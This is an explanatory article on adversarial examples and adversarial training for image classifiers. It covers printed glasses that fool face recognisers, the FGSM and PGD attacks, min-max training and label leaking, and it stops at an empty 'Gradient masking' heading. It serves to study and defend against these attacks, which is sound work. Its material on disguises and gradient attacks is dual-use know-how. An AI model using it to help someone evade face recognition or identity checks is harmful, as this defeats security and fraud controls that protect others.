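# Retraining a classifier on adversarial examples: what it repairs and what it leaves open to other attacks

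## Adversarial examples, disguises and the idea of repair by retraining

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might match a photograph of a face to a person, or a scanned digit to a number from 0 to 9. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier get it wrong, although a person would still classify it correctly. The obvious remedy, called adversarial training, is to collect altered inputs, label them correctly and train the classifier again with them. This can help the classifier resist the kinds of alteration it was trained on, but it can still be open to other attacks.

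### Glasses that fool a face recogniser

The standard example in face recognition is a pair of glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) computed a colour pattern for the front of a thick-rimmed frame, printed it on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, cut it out and stuck it to real glasses. The printing cost about 22 cents a pair. Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test them.

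They tried two kinds of attack. Dodging succeeds if the system identifies the wearer as anyone else, while impersonation requires it to identify the wearer as one chosen person, which is usually harder.

The target was a 39-layer face-recognition network that Parkhi and colleagues had built to recognise 2,622 celebrities. It scored 98.95% on a standard benchmark, but it had not been trained on photographs of Sharif and colleagues, so it would have misidentified them with or without glasses. They therefore kept its first 37 layers, which extract facial features, and trained two versions of a new final stage. One recognised ten people (five from the laboratory and five celebrities), and the other recognised 143 (140 celebrities and the three wearers). On ordinary photographs held back from training, the two versions were right 97.43% and 96.75% of the time.

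Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, keeping a neutral expression and moving slightly between shots. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs, and the success rates below are shares of those photographs.

| Wearer | Network | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third author | 10 people | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
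| Second author | 10 people | 97.22% | The first author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| First author | 10 people | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Third author | 143 people | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Second author | 143 people | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| First author | 143 people | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows what happens if an operator takes the precaution of accepting a name only when the network gives it a high enough probability (0.85 for the smaller network, 0.90 for the larger). These thresholds stopped the two weak impersonations completely but had no effect on the two perfect ones.

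Despite the 80% figure, the first author did not dodge the ten-person network in any photograph while wearing frames of the standard size, which cover about 6% of the image. He needed frames covering 10%. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat glasses as a sign of him, because he was the only person who wore them in the training pictures. If this conjecture is right, the contents of the training set had made the attack harder before anyone tried to defend against it.

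Sharif and colleagues tested the attack with three wearers, one room and one camera, which is enough to show that it is possible but not how often it would work on a street. They list lighting and distance among the conditions they had yet to test.

### From pixels to a name, and back

A photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, or 150,528 numbers in total. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, mostly by multiplying them by stored numbers called weights and adding up the products, and passes the results on. The final stage produces one score per person and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the network's answer is the person with the highest probability.

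Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which is about 0.16 when that probability is 0.85 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases slightly. During training, the program computes the slopes for the weights, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled pictures.

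An attacker can use the same method to change the image instead of the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. To dodge recognition, the attacker changes the pixels to increase the loss for their own name. To impersonate someone, they change the pixels to reduce the loss for that person's name. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently discovered this use of gradients in 2013.

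In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation, based on a weighted sum, of why tiny changes can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker does the most harm by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This shifts the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes only slightly.

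For example, with 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, adversarial changes shift the sum by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift it by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on noise computed to mislead it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for a one-step recipe to work on them too. Writing J for the loss and x for the image, the recipe adds

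ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

to the image: every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The recipe fooled a wide variety of models, which they took as support for their explanation, though other explanations exist. The change can be quite invisible. In an example from lecture notes at MIT, a photograph of a pig with faint noise added comes out as an airliner.

Noise that faint does not survive printing. When Sharif and colleagues let the attack alter the whole face digitally, it succeeded every time while changing the face's pixels by 1.7 on average, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. They put the pattern on glasses frames instead, because it could be as strong as necessary there and people commonly wear glasses.

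The calculation also had to produce a pattern that would work when printed and worn. A single pattern had to work across a set of photographs of the wearer, with the frames shifted and tilted slightly at each step. Neighbouring pixels had to have similar colours, because cameras capture abrupt changes poorly, and the printer had to be able to reproduce those colours. Frames added to photographs digitally achieved every impersonation against the ten-person and 143-person networks, while success rates for the printed frames ranged from 16% to 100%. A full run of 300 steps took about 4.4 hours on a laptop.

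### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Glasses and faint noise are different perturbation types, meaning different sets of permitted alterations. The glasses type allows any pattern inside the frame, about 6.5% of the pixels, and no change elsewhere. A small rotation of the picture would be another type.

When the permitted change is noise, researchers cap its size, and they have three common ways of measuring it:

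- ℓ∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square all the changes, add them and take the root.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

The choice of measure affects which changes count as small. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 of them by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, an ℓ2 size of about 3.9 and an ℓ1 size of about 1,505. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 on all three. A faint haze over the whole image is therefore a hundred times smaller than a single bright dot in ℓ∞, but about 1,500 times larger in ℓ1. A classifier that resists every change up to a given ℓ∞ size may not have been trained on anything like the dot.

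A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker may change, how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the weights and, in NIST's definition, any defence in place. This assumption favours the attacker, and researchers make it to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the classifier's internals and can at most submit pictures and read the outputs. Attackers can also build a substitute model and make adversarial examples that fool it, which often fool the real target too.

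All the attacks with printed glasses were white-box. Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that they trained to recognise ten people, but they only added the glasses to photographs digitally. They attempted four impersonations three times each, and every attempt succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair of faces.

Real fraud is often cruder than this. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up images of somebody else. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the service. A threat model that covers only computed patterns leaves out disguises like wigs, which people can choose without computing a gradient.

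A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a specified attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its clean accuracy was 98.4%. When they let each pixel change by a quarter of the range from blank to full ink, which left the digits readable to a person, its robust accuracy was 1%.

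For a classifier that simple, the one-step method finds the worst permitted change exactly. With a deep network there is usually no such guarantee, so the measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a better attack may lower it. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

### Disguises in 2026

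Researchers have continued to develop attacks of this sort in the decade since the glasses. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, survey 112 methods of hiding a face's identity and credit the 2016 glasses with founding the physical branch, which now also includes hats, stickers, make-up, masks and projected light. They treat the disguises as privacy tools for citizens avoiding surveillance, whereas a security researcher would see the wearer as an intruder, but the calculation is the same in both cases. They also find that the field still lacks standard tests covering video from several angles, mixed sensors or a change in the system's threshold, which makes it risky to compare success rates across papers.

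Several new attacks appeared this year. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted computed stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people and tested them in 1,120 photographs. The patterns worked well against an older family of networks and unevenly against a newer one, and their effect was smaller than in computer simulations. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes a dodging pattern that the attacker displays on a phone screen, and reports tests on commercial services and a real camera. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which appeared in October, uses a theatre trick known as Pepper's ghost to place a reflected image between the face and the lens. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models. Each of these is a new perturbation type for a defender who repairs one attack at a time.

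### The repair and three questions about it

Retraining against the glasses would mean photographing the third author in the frames that make the classifier identify him as John Malkovich, labelling the pictures with his own name, adding them to the training set and training again. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, in a form that keeps generating new attacked images throughout training. Sharif and colleagues did not test adversarial training on their glasses. They suggested using classifiers that rely on the attributes of a face instead of the brightness of its pixels.

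Surveys tend to pass judgement on the repair in a sentence, and the sentences don't quite agree. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, write that training on attacked images can help against the very same line of attack but leaves a system vulnerable to other mechanisms. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, which covers 40 papers, call it uncertain how well such defences carry over to unknown attacks. Part of the trouble is that "does it work?" runs together three questions:

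1. Does the retrained classifier get the same attacked images right? These are stored attacks: the attacker made them against the old version and reuses them unchanged. Here the third author simply puts the Malkovich frames back on.
2. Does it withstand a fresh attack of the same kind? The attacker now computes a new pattern against the repaired network. At the 2016 prices that means an afternoon on a laptop and another 22 cents.
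3. What happens under a different kind of attack, such as a sticker on a hat, or faint noise over the whole picture?

Retraining could leave a classifier vulnerable to other attacks in more than one way. Training on glasses might not improve its resistance to the hat sticker, or might make the sticker more effective than before. Training on both might make the classifier less resistant to each attack than one trained on that attack alone.

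To find out whether training on glasses left the sticker problem alone or made it worse, one has to attack the classifier with stickers before and after the repair. Finding out whether the two defences weaken each other requires a different experiment, in which one trains three classifiers, on glasses, on stickers and on both, and runs both attacks against each.

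## How a classifier is retrained on adversarial examples

An engineer can make all the attacked pictures for the training data before retraining starts, or keep making new ones while the classifier learns. The two methods lead to different classifiers, even when they use the same attack and labels.

### Attacking once, or at every step

The one-off method is short:

1. Take the finished classifier and attack a set of its training pictures.
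2. Give each attacked picture the label of the original.
3. Add the attacked pictures to the training set.
4. Train the classifier again on the enlarged set.

These attacks are stored, so by the end of retraining they target an outdated version of the classifier. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used a related method, in which the attacked images come from other, already trained networks. They wanted to resist black-box attackers, who also have to work from a substitute model.

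The other method puts the attack inside the training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, wrote it down as a loop and ran it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

1. Draw a batch of 32 pictures from the training set.
2. Attack 16 of them, using the network's weights as they stand at that moment.
3. Swap the attacked versions in for the originals and keep the labels.
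4. Compute the loss on the mixed batch and update the weights once.
5. Repeat with the next batch until accuracy stops improving.

Training ran for about 150,000 updates on 50 machines, each with its own batch of 32 pictures, and the first 10,000 updates included no attacked pictures. The network therefore trained on more than 100 million attacked pictures, each made for a single update.

### The min-max objective

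Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal of this loop in one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for all the weights of the classifier.
- x is a picture and y is its correct label.
- δ is the change that the attacker adds to the picture.
- S is the set of permitted changes, for example all those that move no pixel by more than ε.
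- L is the loss (the previous section called it J).
- E is the average over pictures. In practice this means the training set.

The inner step, the "max", is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer step, the "min", is the training, which looks for weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. If the worst loss on a picture is close to zero, no permitted change to that picture fools the classifier, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one. This guarantee covers only the changes in S, so if S contains only faint noise, glasses may still fool the classifier.

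The order of the two steps determines whether the attacker or the classifier moves last. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of Mądry and Kolter's 2018 online tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, explains that when the "max" is on the inside, the attacker sees the finished weights and fits the attack to them. Training on stored attacks reverses this order, because the attack is fixed before the classifier adapts to it. A stored attack is only one of the permitted changes, so the loss on it can't exceed the worst-case loss and may be far lower.

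### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

For a deep network, finding the worst permitted change exactly is far too slow to do at every update, so training programs settle for a good approximation. The cheapest is the one-step recipe from the previous section, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the list of pixel slopes, and "sign" keeps only their direction. FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original picture, and moves every pixel the full distance ε. This works well if the slopes stay much the same along the way, but if they change, the attack can miss pixel changes that would raise the loss L more.

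Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The picture after t steps is xₜ, and α is the length of a step. Π stands for projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest permitted one if a step has taken it outside the limit. When the limit applies to each pixel, projection clips each pixel's value to its permitted range. Suppose a pixel originally has brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so it must stay between 92 and 108. If the attack starts it at 103 and the slope stays positive, its brightness goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the slope changes sign on the way, the attack reverses the direction in which it changes the brightness, which FGSM can't do.

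PGD can still stop at a change that raises the loss, but not by as much as possible. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different changes, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attack that uses only the slope of the loss is unlikely to find a much worse change than PGD does. They acknowledged that a few isolated, much worse changes could still exist.

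The outer step then treats the attacked picture like any other training picture. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this even though new weights would lead the attacker to choose a different change. If δ already maximises the loss, readjusting it after a tiny shift in the weights would barely increase the loss. The slope of the worst-case loss therefore equals the ordinary slope at the attacked picture.

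The theorem assumes an exact attack and a smooth loss, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) calculated how much weak attacks can harm training, in a variant where the attacker is penalized for moving a picture instead of being held to a fixed limit. The trained model's distance from the best possible one is at most a term that shrinks as training goes on plus the average amount by which the attacks fell short of the worst case. Longer training does not remove the second term. Their proof needs a loss that is convex in the weights (shaped like a bowl), which a neural network's is not, although they expect something similar to hold near a local minimum.

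### A worked example with 100 pixels

This is easy to see in a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, because its worst case has an exact formula. For example, a picture might have 100 pixels, and every weight in the classifier might be 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative. The picture scores +2, and a positive score is correct. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.25.

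The best attack moves every pixel by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and all 100 together lower it by 2.5. The score falls from +2 to −0.5 and the answer flips. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−score)), the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.97.

The same reasoning works for any linear classifier. Write y = +1 or −1 for the correct class and call y times the score the margin, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the margin by y · wᵢ · δᵢ, where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. The lowest value that the attacker can give this term is −ε|wᵢ|. The attacker can do this at every pixel independently, so

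worst margin = margin − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−margin + ε · Σ|wᵢ|)).

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) starts from this formula. A linear score has the same slopes everywhere, so extra PGD steps give no improvement over FGSM here.

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version, in which the way the attacker's change is measured determines how the weights are measured. An ℓ∞ limit on the change corresponds to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10 in the example. An ℓ2 limit corresponds to their Euclidean length, which is 1, and an ℓ1 limit to the largest absolute weight, which is 0.1. Training against each type of attack therefore penalizes a different measure of the weights' size.

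### What the training does to the weights

Suppose that 20 of the 100 pixels are strong evidence for the correct class and the other 80 are weak evidence. A pixel's signal is the amount by which its value favours the correct class under the original weights. If the signal is 0.4 for each strong pixel and 0.15 for each weak one, the score is 0.1 × (20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.15) = 2, as before.

Ordinary training on this picture raises each weight in proportion to its signal. The clean score goes up, but so does the sum of the absolute weights. With these numbers the two effects cancel, and the score under attack stays at −0.5 however long training lasts.

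Training on the worst case subtracts the permitted change from each pixel's signal. A strong pixel still has 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 left, so its weight grows. A weak pixel has 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, so its weight shrinks to zero. It stays there because if the weight changed sign, the attacker would reverse the direction of the change. The classifier ends up using only pixels whose signal is larger than the permitted change.

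Stored attacks lack this reversal. In the stored copy of the picture, every weak pixel stays shifted slightly toward the wrong class, so the classifier can improve its score by giving those pixels weights of the opposite sign. It learns to use the stored change itself as evidence for the correct class. The table compares the results of training on this one picture with each method. The one-off method uses the clean picture and its stored copy, while the loop attacks the picture afresh at each step. Only the ratio between strong and weak weights affects the answers, so the strong weights are set at 0.4 in both cases.

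| Classifier | Strong weights | Weak weights | Clean score | Score under stored attack | Score under fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.1 | 0.1 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Retrained with the stored copy | 0.4 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Retrained with a new attack at each step | 0.4 | 0 | +3.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

The one-off repair looks better than the loop on the stored attack, but it fails against a fresh attack by a larger margin than the untreated classifier did. This example, with one picture and a linear classifier, is an extreme case, and experiments are needed to show how often real networks behave this way.

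The bottom row is consistent with a theorem by Feng and Paudice. For a linear classifier, and data that some linear classifier can separate even under attack, they prove that the loop turns the weights towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. This holds for any constant step size, but convergence is very slow. They also show that large steps, which can speed up ordinary training, may not help here, because for any training budget there are datasets on which the loss stays well above its minimum.

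Ribeiro and colleagues compare the effect of ℓ∞ adversarial training on linear models to Lasso, a statistical method that sets many weights to zero by penalising their absolute size. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that Lasso's penalty applies however well the model performs, whereas the penalty in adversarial training sits inside the loss function and fades once the margin is large enough. In experiments on handwritten digits, they successfully trained a network with attacks of size 0.25, but a Lasso-style penalty on its first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, kept its error on the training data above 5%.

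Something similar can happen in a deep network. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of an adversarially trained digit classifier used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters ignored pixels below a certain brightness, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

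### The first results, 2013 to 2017

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced adversarial examples for deep networks and tried training on them. Their attack used L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine, to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. This was too slow to run on every batch, so they kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it, and mixed it into the training data. Their method falls between training on a fixed set of stored attacks and generating new attacks for every batch.

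A small network trained this way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test digits. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Szegedy and colleagues saw an improvement only when they also attacked the outputs of the network's inner layers. All these error rates are for unaltered digits. The researchers did not report how the retrained network did under attack, so the results don't show whether it became more secure.

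FGSM takes little enough computation to generate new attacks at every training update. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on attacked ones, and kept their limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel. Retraining reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attacks made against the original network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the retrained one. When the retrained network misclassified an attacked digit, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

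"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for two networks trained on random noise of the same size. Their error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, about as bad as with no defence, so the benefit of adversarial training came from choosing harmful changes rather than simply from altering the pictures. However, the paper tested the retrained network with the same one-step attack used to train it.

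Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD). During training, the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 and could change each pixel by at most 0.3. The trained classifier got 98.8% of clean digits right, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps and tried 20 starting points for each digit. A network with ordinary training got 99.2% of clean digits right, but 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

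The second task was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. The permitted change was 8 on the 255-point brightness scale, and the attack used in training took 7 steps of size 2. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised robust accuracy against a 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory" and invited other researchers to attack both networks.

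### Choosing the mix, the strength and the number of steps

The formula leaves several practical decisions open, including how many clean pictures to keep. Mądry and colleagues used only attacked ones. Kurakin and colleagues attacked half of each batch and gave each attacked picture 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so attacked pictures made up about 23% of the total weight. They found that this worked better on ImageNet than attacking the whole batch. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* also recommends including some loss on clean pictures, since this slightly improves accuracy on them, which adversarial training tends to lower.

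Another decision is the size of the permitted change, ε. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on one fixed ε resisted only changes of that size, so they drew a new ε at random for each picture, between 0 and 16 on the 255-point scale, with small values more common. Mądry and colleagues' networks, trained at one value, did at least as well against all smaller changes, though the digit classifier failed abruptly at values slightly above it. The results probably differ because Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM-style attacks, which always jump the full distance, while Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which starts at a random point and produces attacked pictures throughout the permitted range.

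The size of the changes allowed in training also has an upper limit. If each pixel of a digit can change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell them apart. Training against a strong attack can also prevent a small network from learning the task. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every picture, although they could learn the task from clean data. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes starting with weak attacks and strengthening them as training proceeds.

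The number of PGD steps determines how close the attack comes to the worst case. Recent work uses fewer than the 40 steps of the 2017 digit experiment. *SORA* (2026), for example, trains with either 2 steps of size 4 or 10 steps of size 2, on the same 255-point scale. Each attack starts from a random point because the network may otherwise learn to flatten its loss only at the starting point and leave it steep nearby. Training can then appear to have worked when it hasn't.

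### What the attacks cost in computing

Each attack step needs a backward pass, which computes the slopes, and the weight update needs one more. Training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 times as many backward passes as ordinary training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives twice the usual number for FGSM, three times for 2-step PGD and four times for 3-step PGD. By the same rule, the 7-step training on CIFAR-10 needed eight times as many, and the 40-step training on digits 41 times.

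Training time grows a little more slowly than the number of attack steps, because part of the work is the same however many steps the attack takes. Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) imply about 13 seconds for one pass through the training data with 3-step PGD and about 110 seconds with 40 steps. The amount of computation was once a serious obstacle on large datasets. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet, which took 53 machines in parallel.

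The attack used in training has to be quick because it runs again for each update. The glasses attack takes 4.4 hours a run on a laptop, so repeating it for 150,000 updates would take about 75 years.

Researchers have tried to make every part of the loop more efficient. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews several of these methods. One method, FreeAT, uses the same backward pass to improve the attack and update the weights. Others return to a single attack step and try to make it more reliable, since a classifier trained with one-step attacks can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger ones. For large models, some methods save memory by updating only a small set of added weights. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) cuts the number of pictures instead, for example by running PGD only on those the classifier is close to getting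 wrong.

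## Whether the repair survives a fresh attack of the same kind

After retraining a classifier, an engineer will probably retest it on the old attacked pictures, and it will usually classify them correctly. This is little evidence of security, because an attacker can compute new attacked pictures.

Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after running the same 7-step PGD attack against three networks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. This fell to 86.0% on attacks computed against a copy with only ordinary training, 64.2% on attacks computed against a second adversarially trained copy, and 50.0% on attacks computed against the network itself. A test on stored attacks corresponds to the 86.0% result, so it would suggest that the attack lowers accuracy by about one point, when a fresh attack lowers it by 37.

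The old attacks were computed against the weights the classifier had before retraining. An engineer can still use them to test how the retrained classifier handles attackers who can't compute new ones, such as someone wearing glasses printed to fool last year's version of the system.

### Retraining on ordinary glasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, returned to the printed glasses but retrained the face recognisers before attacking them. Two of the four networks used the same VGG feature-extracting layers as in 2016, and the other two used OpenFace, a much smaller network suited to phones. In each pair, one network recognised 10 people and the other recognised 143.

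To get a supply of glasses, the researchers first collected 8,340 pictures of real frames from the web, copied the colours and textures onto a single frame shape, and trained a generator (a network that turns random numbers into pictures) to produce similar designs. Although they had not optimised these designs to fool a classifier, when they added them digitally to test photographs, the 143-person VGG network misidentified the wearer 26.87% of the time and the 10-person version 7.81%. They suspected this was because some people in the training data had never worn glasses.

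To repair this, they added two copies of every training photograph, each with a pair of generated glasses on the face, and filled half of each training batch with them. Accidental dodging fell to at most 4.60% on both VGG networks. Adding more than two copies brought no further improvement. The OpenFace networks needed extra layers and 10 or 100 copies of each photograph, and still made more mistakes than the VGG networks.

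The researchers then computed fresh attacks against the retrained networks by further training the generator that had produced the ordinary glasses. Its designs had to make the face recogniser, whose weights stayed fixed, misidentify the wearer. They also had to make another network, which was learning to tell real designs from generated ones, classify them as real. A dodge counted only if the wearer's own name received a probability below 0.01, and an impersonation only if the target's name received more than 0.92.

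| Retrained network | Clean accuracy | Accidental dodging | Dodging, optimised glasses | Impersonation, optimised glasses | Dodging, restricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| VGG, 143 people | 98% | 5% | 100% | 88% | 53% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 14% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 86% | 22% | 100% | 90% | 85% |

Every attempt to dodge with optimised glasses succeeded on all four networks. The choice of fresh attack also matters. The last column gives the results for PGD confined to the frames and limited to changing each colour value by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who tested the 143-person VGG network only with this attack would have concluded that the network stopped nearly half of all attempts.

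Sharif and colleagues also tried six new frame shapes against the two larger networks. Three worked about as well as the original, so an attacker has some choice of frame, but the overall success rate did not rise.

The researchers also tested a second defence, a detector attached to the VGG network that classifies each input as attacked or normal. They trained it on 20 photographs of each of 170 people, plus an attacked version of each photograph. On 20 new people it caught every attack and raised no false alarms. The researchers then changed the attack so that it had to fool both the detector and the face recogniser. Dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on the smaller network and 90% on the larger. The designs looked slightly less realistic, and people took 43% of them for real glasses, compared with 49% without the detector.

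### The printed versions

For the physical trials, three of the researchers wore 3D-printed frames with the patterns stuck to the front. A camera filmed them as they moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. The four networks misidentified the three wearers in an average of 97% of video frames, and in 81% in the worst case. Impersonation was less reliable. Some wearers had to try as many as four targets, and the attempts the researchers then counted had an average success rate of 68%, ranging from 3% to 100%. In a separate trial, the researchers varied the light from as dim as a corridor to as bright as a shop, and dodging recognition still succeeded 96% of the time on average.

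The same trials included the 2016 method, which succeeded on average 67% of the time for dodging and 31% for impersonation. For the first author, it never worked against three of the four retrained networks and worked in 36% of frames against the fourth. With the new method, he dodged the four networks in 81% to 100% of frames. If the researchers had tested the retrained networks only with the older method and only on him, the repair would have looked like a success.

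An attacker doesn't always need a pattern computed for their own face. Sharif and colleagues optimised glasses designs on photographs of 100 people and selected ten. In digital tests, 92% of the remaining people could avoid being recognised by the 143-person VGG network with at least one of the ten designs.

The glasses in the training data were ordinary designs, so this was not adversarial training in the usual sense. It resembles the experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on random noise and found them almost as vulnerable as before. The researchers reported the optimised attacks only on retrained networks, so their results don't show whether the extra glasses made those attacks harder. They suggested adding optimised designs to the training data as a future defence. Other researchers later trained face recognisers on adversarial rectangles, which is a closer test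 of the idea.

### Label leaking

Training on real attacks, recomputed at every step, can also fail if the attack is too weak. One warning sign is a classifier that does better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs using FGSM attacks. It got 76.6% of clean pictures right, but 88.7% of those that FGSM had altered by up to 8 on the 255-point brightness scale.

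FGSM uses the correct label when it computes the slopes. Kurakin and colleagues believe that its single step changes the picture in a simple, predictable way, and that the network learns to infer the label from this change. They call this label leaking, and count a label as leaked if the network is right about a picture when the attack uses the true label but wrong about the same picture when the attack doesn't use it.

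The effect disappeared with many-step attacks, whose patterns are less predictable, and with attacks that don't use the true label. One attack of the second kind pushes the picture towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. A network trained and tested with this attack classified 77.3% of clean pictures correctly and between 72.0% and 73.4% of attacked ones.

Label leaking is easy to miss when the attack also causes many errors. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 and found that it leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the classifier was still less accurate on attacked digits than on clean ones.

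There is some disagreement about the cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks made without the true labels. It suggests that, after one-step training, a small step along the slope can lower the loss, so the attack helps the classifier. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), starting the one-step attack from a random point during training helped prevent the problem.

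Keeping the true label out of the attack does not make one-step training secure, though. Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier on the one-step least-likely-class attack. With changes of up to 16, this raised accuracy under that attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. When the attack instead took many small steps towards the same class, accuracy was 1.5% with the training and 0.7% without it.

### Gradient masking

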